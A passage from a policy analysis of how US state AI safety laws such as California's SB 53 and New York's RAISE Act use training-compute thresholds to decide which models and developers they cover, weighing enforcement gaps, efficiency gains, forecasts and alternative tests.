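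No Chinese model is known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. Two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V2, were below 10^25, and Singer and Phillips-Robins noted that DeepSeek's newer models also fell outside SB 53. Yet Epoch found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, was only six or seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. Chinese developers may have passed 10^26 since these estimates were made.

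### Developers outside the United States

None of the three state laws exempts foreign companies. SB 53 applies to any "person" who trains a large enough model, and its revenue test doesn't distinguish between sales in California and China. ByteDance or Huawei would be a large frontier developer as soon as it started training a model using more than 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's own revenue is much smaller, but its founder also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, so the fund's revenue would probably count.

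Both the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act and the amended law apply to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so a Beijing company that offers its model to New Yorkers is in scope. Publishing weights for anyone to download also counts as deployment. AI Alliance, the open-source association that opposed the act, argued that foreign developers would be out of scope and could keep releasing models in the United States, but neither version supports that.

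The association's worry is more justified for enforcement. A New York court can fine a foreign company only if the company has sufficient ties to the state. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that New Jersey courts couldn't hear a claim against an English manufacturer whose machine had injured a worker there, because the company hadn't aimed its business at New Jersey. A Chinese developer with paying subscribers in New York would have trouble using that defence, but one that posted its weights on a website and never dealt with a New Yorker would have a decent chance of succeeding with it.

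Even if the state won, it would still have to collect the money. It could try to seize the company's American offices, bank accounts or customer payments, but foreign courts generally don't enforce American fines. A company with a large American business therefore has a strong reason to comply, while one that only gives away model weights has very little.

New York may be able to penalize American companies that host models from foreign developers who haven't filed a disclosure statement. Large frontier developers must file this statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A privately held company's statement must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the previous five years. The penalty clause applies to "any person" who operates a large frontier model in New York without the required filing. The state could argue that this includes an American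 cloud company running an unregistered Chinese developer's model. The cloud company would answer that only the developer has a duty to file, and that the statute doesn't define "large frontier model". California's law has no comparable clause, so an American company can host a foreign model there without taking on any of the developer's duties.

### When a developer keeps its compute secret

SB 53 doesn't require a developer's report on a new model to include the number of operations used to train it. The developer counts the operations itself, and if it concludes that the total is below 10^26, it doesn't have to tell anyone. New York's public register won't settle whether a model is above that threshold either, because companies add themselves to it.

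A developer that falsely denies its model is large enough to be covered might not violate the ban on misleading statements. That ban covers statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, and a claim that a model took 9 × 10^25 operations is arguably about neither. The developer would still break the law by failing to publish the required documents, but the state would first have to prove that the model was large enough.

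Outside estimates of training compute are often too rough to prove that a model crosses a threshold. When a developer publishes nothing useful, Epoch estimates compute from the model's test scores. When it checked this method on models whose true figures it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen2.5-72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above AB 1's threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. With an average error, a model estimated at 2 × 10^26 operations could have used only 9 × 10^25.

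The Grok 3 estimate is better because xAI and Elon Musk talked about their hardware and training times. Companies near the coverage threshold therefore have a reason to say less, since the easiest way to avoid a dispute over whether they are covered is to publish nothing about their chips, data or model size.

An attorney general can subpoena training logs and cloud bills, but first needs some reason to suspect the company. SB 1047 would have given the state another source of evidence, the customer records of companies that rent out large computing clusters. No enacted law requires those records, so the state depends on whistleblowers, leaks and what developers choose to announce.

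California could fix part of the problem soon. The California Department of Technology's first review of SB 53's definitions is due by January 1, 2027, and the department took public comments until June 1, 2026. It could recommend that every company training general-purpose models with more than, say, 10^25 operations state whether each model exceeds 10^26. A yes or no would reveal little to competitors, and the legislature could penalize false answers.

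## Does training compute pick out the dangerous models?

Even a complete public list of models trained with more than 10^26 operations wouldn't show whether those models are the ones most likely to cause a catastrophe. Newsom doubted that they were when he vetoed SB 1047. Two research papers from 2024 reached different conclusions about how well compute indicates danger, and some of their predictions can now be checked.

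### Why legislators count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler 2024) makes a detailed case for using training compute to identify models that may be dangerous. It starts from scaling laws, which describe how models trained with more operations make fewer errors in predicting text. A model that makes fewer errors can usually do more, which makes it more useful to criminals. People also rely more on a more capable model, so its failures do more damage.

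Each of these steps is only roughly true. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly, and a few get worse for a while as models grow. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well everyone else can defend themselves. Heim and Koessler therefore call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

Supporters of compute thresholds still prefer them to the alternatives because a developer can calculate training compute cheaply and in advance. Compute is also hard to fake. A company can deliberately do badly on a test, but if it halves its training compute without improving its methods, it gets a weaker model. Companies that rent out chips could confirm the amount of compute used without seeing the model's design or data, though no enacted state law requires them to. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts many of the criticisms and gives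 ease of use as the main reason laws rely on compute anyway.

Heim and Koessler wanted to use a compute threshold only as a first filter. A developer whose model crossed it would have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results would then determine most of the safeguards. SB 53 follows roughly this order, except that each large developer decides for itself which test results require more safeguards.

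### What the count leaves out

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, published the best-known criticism in the same year. She argued that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026) and that thresholds written into law would probably fail to reduce risk.

Efficiency is the most obvious difficulty. Suppose better training methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. An ability that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would then take:

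2026: 3.3 × 10^25

2027: 1.1 × 10^25

2028: 3.7 × 10^24

By 2028, a model with that ability could be below even the 10^25 threshold in AB 1.

A model's abilities also depend on the quality of its training data. The formula C = 6 × N × D counts tokens regardless of their content, so a trillion tokens of sports news add as many operations as a trillion tokens of virology papers. Distillation and fine-tuning let a developer reuse abilities that came from someone else's training compute.

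Work done after the main training run can also improve a model substantially with little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can help as much as multiplying the training compute by 5 to 20. On those figures, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

The hardest problem for a training threshold is computing at the time of use. Many models give better answers if they can reason for longer or make many attempts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a threshold might become as powerful as one above it this way. Take a model with 50 billion active parameters that writes a million tokens while looking for a software flaw:

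2 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^6 = 10^17 operations

That costs about 19 cents at $2.74 per chip-hour and the chip speed used earlier. Ten thousand times as much computing costs about $1,900. Real costs would be higher because chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text. Even so, a criminal group that could never train a large model could still afford this.

Running a weak model with more computing improves it only up to a point. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* questions whether a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, could make good use of 100,000 times the normal amount. But this extra computing is hard to count in a law, because the total depends on what each user does with the model after its release.

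Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper lacked nuance about the purpose of compute thresholds, which serve as a first filter and so don't have to measure risk precisely. They expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, if at all.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Hooker was right about efficiency. In December 2024, DeepSeek released an open-weight model, V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of training data:

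6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 operations

In DeepSeek's tests, V3 beat Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released five months earlier, on most standard benchmarks. V3 was trained with less than a tenth of the compute. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason at length before answering. It did about as well in mathematics and coding as o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. Both V3 and R1 were trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

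Capability also stopped rising consistently with training compute among OpenAI's own models. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 but used less training compute. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only the main training run, because later work usually added only about 1% to its compute. That advice went out of date as developers put more computing into reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts the later work, which now looks like the better choice.

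These benchmarks mostly measure useful abilities, and there is less evidence on dangerous ones. The clearest evidence is Epoch AI's finding that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. It is unclear whether GLM-5.3 got that close through more computing or better methods, but based on public information, no state safety law clearly covers it. The lag in biology could be longer or shorter. A model's ability to help with a pathogen is much harder to measure than its hacking ability, because the most informative tests need human experts.

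Heim and Koessler were right that large models still matter most at the frontier. Anthropic, which has one of the largest computing budgets in the world, reported in spring 2026 that its model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. A compute threshold is fairly good at identifying the companies that will reach a dangerous ability first, but poor at identifying everyone who has it a year later. For hacking, the threshold seems to give about half a year's warning, which is useful only if somebody uses the time to fix the vulnerable software.

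### Harmless models covered, dangerous models missed

Any threshold can cover a model that would never have hurt anyone, which wastes the developer's money and the regulator's time, or it can miss a dangerous one. Lowering the threshold means missing fewer dangerous models but covering more harmless ones.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many models different thresholds would cover. They projected that the compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training models for release, and divided that share between large and small models in the same proportions as developers had from 2017 to 2023.

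| Models released worldwide | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| End of 2028, median forecast | 165 | 81 |
| End of 2028, 90% interval | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |

In April 2025, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would have covered about fifteen times as many models. By the end of 2028, the forecast is that it would only double the number. The forecast includes models American law might never cover, such as those available only in China, and its database omits many less prominent models. But if it is roughly right, AB 1's lower threshold will soon seem much less drastic than it does now.

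Whether those extra models are worth covering depends on what the law asks of them. Suppose a proper assessment of catastrophic risk costs $1 million per model:

(165 − 81) × $1 million = $84 million

Against a possible loss of $50 billion, that is worth paying if the assessments together lower the chance of the loss by more than:

$84 million ÷ $50 billion = about 0.17%

That is plausible but hardly certain, because an assessment prevents harm only if the developer acts on it. If the duty were a half-page report costing $5,000, the total cost would be $420,000, and a reduction of less than 0.001% would justify it. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that a stricter requirement needs a higher threshold. AB 1 follows this logic by reserving its heaviest duties for the developers that spend the most.

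Broad coverage can strain regulators as well as cost money. Kumar and Manning warn that if governments underestimate how many models their rules cover, they may hire too few people to enforce them. A state office that can read 80 risk assessments carefully may only skim them all, including the important ones, if it receives 165.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

A fixed statutory threshold becomes easier or harder to meet as technology changes, depending on what it counts. SB 1047 and Rhode Island's H 5224 required both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, using H100 chips at $1.80 an hour. That implies about 39 million chip-hours, compared with 69 million in the earlier examples, so they must have assumed that each chip would do nearly 1.8 times as much useful work per hour. On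 their figures, which they describe as optimistic, the dollar test would have decided coverage from the start.

They also report that the computing a dollar buys had been doubling every 2.1 years. Applied to the $190 million that 10^26 operations cost in late 2026, this gives:

| Date | Cost of 10^26 operations | Smallest model a rule requiring both would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | $190 million | 10^26 operations |
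| Early 2029 | $95 million | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| Early 2031 | $48 million | 2.1 × 10^26 |

Progress won't be that smooth, and chip rents rose sharply in 2026. But in the long run, a fixed dollar test lets a developer use more operations before the law applies, while better methods reduce the number it needs to build a dangerous model.

A rule based only on the number of training operations covers more organizations as computing gets cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $48 million in 2031, many startups and perhaps some universities could afford them. The revenue tests in California and Illinois would exempt most of these organizations from the full duties.

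It isn't obvious whether legislators should raise or lower a compute threshold. Better training methods are a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it, such as evidence that the models above it are harmless, better defences against misuse, or too heavy a burden on small companies. Only the first two are about danger. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), comments from the legal research institute LawAI, warned that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete and supported updating them.

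### Other ways to choose whom to cover

The table compares the main options on the criteria in SB 53's yearly review (advance notice, simplicity and outside checks) and lists the most likely error with each option.

| Test | Known before training? | Simple? | Checkable from outside? | Most likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of operations | Yes | Yes | Roughly | Misses efficient models |
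| Operations and cost | Usually, but prices move | Fairly | Poorly | Misses large models as chips get cheaper |
| Company revenue or research spending | Usually | Revenue yes, research spending less so | Revenue yes, research spending poorly | Misses small companies |
| Dangerous abilities | No | No | Only with access to the model | Misses abilities the tests fail to find |
| Distance from the largest training run | Only if the state announces the figure first | Yes, once announced | Roughly | Drops models that are still dangerous |
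| Official designation | No | Yes, once announced | Yes | Comes too late |

In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should cover companies instead of particular models, because the risks come from everything a frontier company does, including how it protects unreleased models and uses them internally. This approach deals well with distillation and computing at the time of use, since a covered company would have duties for its small models too. It also stops a company from avoiding the rules by splitting up a training run.

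A single financial measure can miss a company that is large in other ways. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists six measures of size: revenue, research spending, operations, a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, and more than 500 employees working on AI. A laboratory with rich investors and no customers would meet the fundraising measure but not SB 53's revenue test. Some of these measures can be hard to apply, because investors may value a private company only once a year and managers can argue over which employees work on AI. The initiative also requires the company to develop or control systems with frontier capabilities.

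Tests based on a company's characteristics, such as its revenue, investors or employees, miss cases like two people removing the safeguards from an open-weight model, because they have almost none of these. Adding more measures of the company doesn't fix this.

Testing for dangerous abilities comes closest to measuring what legislators care about, and it would cover a small model as readily as a large one. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so a law that relied on these tests couldn't require precautions during training. Developers would also have a reason to test lazily if a low score let them avoid expensive duties. Heim and Koessler recommend testing a version of the model that the developer has fine-tuned to bring out its full abilities, and somebody would have to check that the developer had tried to do so.

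A threshold that moves with the frontier would limit growth in the number of covered models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a law covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The largest known run is Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold today would be 5 × 10^25. If a competitor revealed a run of 5 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, would fall below it.

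A competitor's bigger model wouldn't make Grok 3 any less dangerous, so it isn't a good reason to stop regulating Grok 3. There may be other good reasons, for instance if defenders have had two years to prepare for what it can do. The rule also depends on the competitor's training compute, which the competitor may keep secret. The state could solve part of the problem by announcing a compute threshold each year for the following year.

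The European Union combines a threshold with official designation. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can try to rebut that presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its abilities and number of users. Regulators can therefore correct the threshold when it includes a model that doesn't pose systemic risk or misses one that does. CSIS concludes that the European rules cover more models than any US state law does.

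Designation needs a regulator with enough expertise to find the right models, and developers can't always predict its decisions. It also works badly for open-weight models, because the regulator may learn what a model can do only after thousands of people have downloaded it. The regulator could still require the developer to test its next model properly. New York has a dedicated AI office, but the RAISE Act doesn't give the state power to designate a model below 10^26 operations.

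A law needs more than one test to decide which models and developers it covers. A low compute threshold suits cheap duties, such as a short public report, because developers can tell in advance whether it applies. A threshold based on spending or revenue suits expensive duties, such as audits. A power to designate individual models would cover small ones that turn out to be dangerous.

### California's first review

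As of early December, the California Department of Technology doesn't appear to have published its first review of SB 53's definitions, which is due by January 1, 2027. The review's entry in California's list of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows no filing date. The Government Operations Agency's November report, which proposed heavier duties, was a separate project.

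The department's instructions limit what its review is likely to achieve. The department has to recommend definitions that keep "frontier model" at the frontier of AI development and "large frontier developer" limited to well-resourced companies. The definitions must also match any federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes. None of these criteria is directly about whether the definitions cover the models most likely to do harm.

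The department could therefore follow its instructions by recommending a higher threshold every time the largest models grow, even as smaller ones become more dangerous. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's opening findings, which AGORA reproduces, that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

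AB 1 may be that legislation. Bauer-Kahan introduced it less than four weeks before the review was due, so legislators may debate a threshold of 10^25 operations whether or not the department has advised them.

A change in California alone would also end the near-uniformity among the three state laws. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that states should share one definition of the frontier, because five or ten more versions would make compliance much harder. That is a good reason for states to change the compute threshold together, but a weaker reason to keep a threshold that no longer works, since a shared definition misses the same models in every state that uses it.

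### Whether strict liability needs a threshold

Every covered developer bears the cost of complying with a disclosure law, even if its model never hurts anyone, while strict liability costs most developers of harmless models very little because they rarely have to pay damages. Heim and Koessler say that tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, shouldn't depend on compute thresholds.

Suppose a startup's small model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 million injury, and a 1% chance of attracting a groundless lawsuit that costs $300,000 to defend:

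Expected damages: 0.01% × $1 million = $100 a year

Expected legal costs: 1% × $300,000 = $3,000 a year

The total is tiny compared with a $1 million risk assessment, but nearly all of it comes from lawsuits the startup would win. Strict liability could make such lawsuits more common, since a victim no longer has to identify a precaution the developer missed. Insurance could cost even more, because an insurer that can't tell a harmless model from a dangerous one will charge both developers a similar premium. A small company may also find no insurer willing to cover it.

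A compute threshold removes those costs but makes it harder for victims to recover their losses. Under H 5224, the bookkeeper who lost $30,000 to an AI agent could recover without proving negligence if training the model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but not if it took 9 × 10^25. The bookkeeper would also have to prove how much compute the training used. A private victim usually has to file a lawsuit before being able to demand training records, while a state attorney general can subpoena them before deciding whether to sue.

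A threshold also distorts developers' choices more when more money depends on it. Heim and Koessler are right that a developer can't cut its compute substantially without getting a weaker model, but stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 operations instead of 10^26 would make almost no difference to the model. Few companies would do that to avoid a short report, but many more would to avoid strict liability for a catastrophe.

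There is still a case for protecting the smallest developers. The student in the H 8052 example, who spent 67 cents fine-tuning a model, can't pay a large judgment and probably can't buy insurance, so liability would do little for victims and might stop students from sharing their work. An exemption for people who release models for free, or a cap on what an individual owes, would address that problem more directly than a training-compute threshold. Either would leave some victims with only a negligence claim, but the exemption, unlike the threshold, wouldn't protect a rich company that charged for an efficiently trained model.
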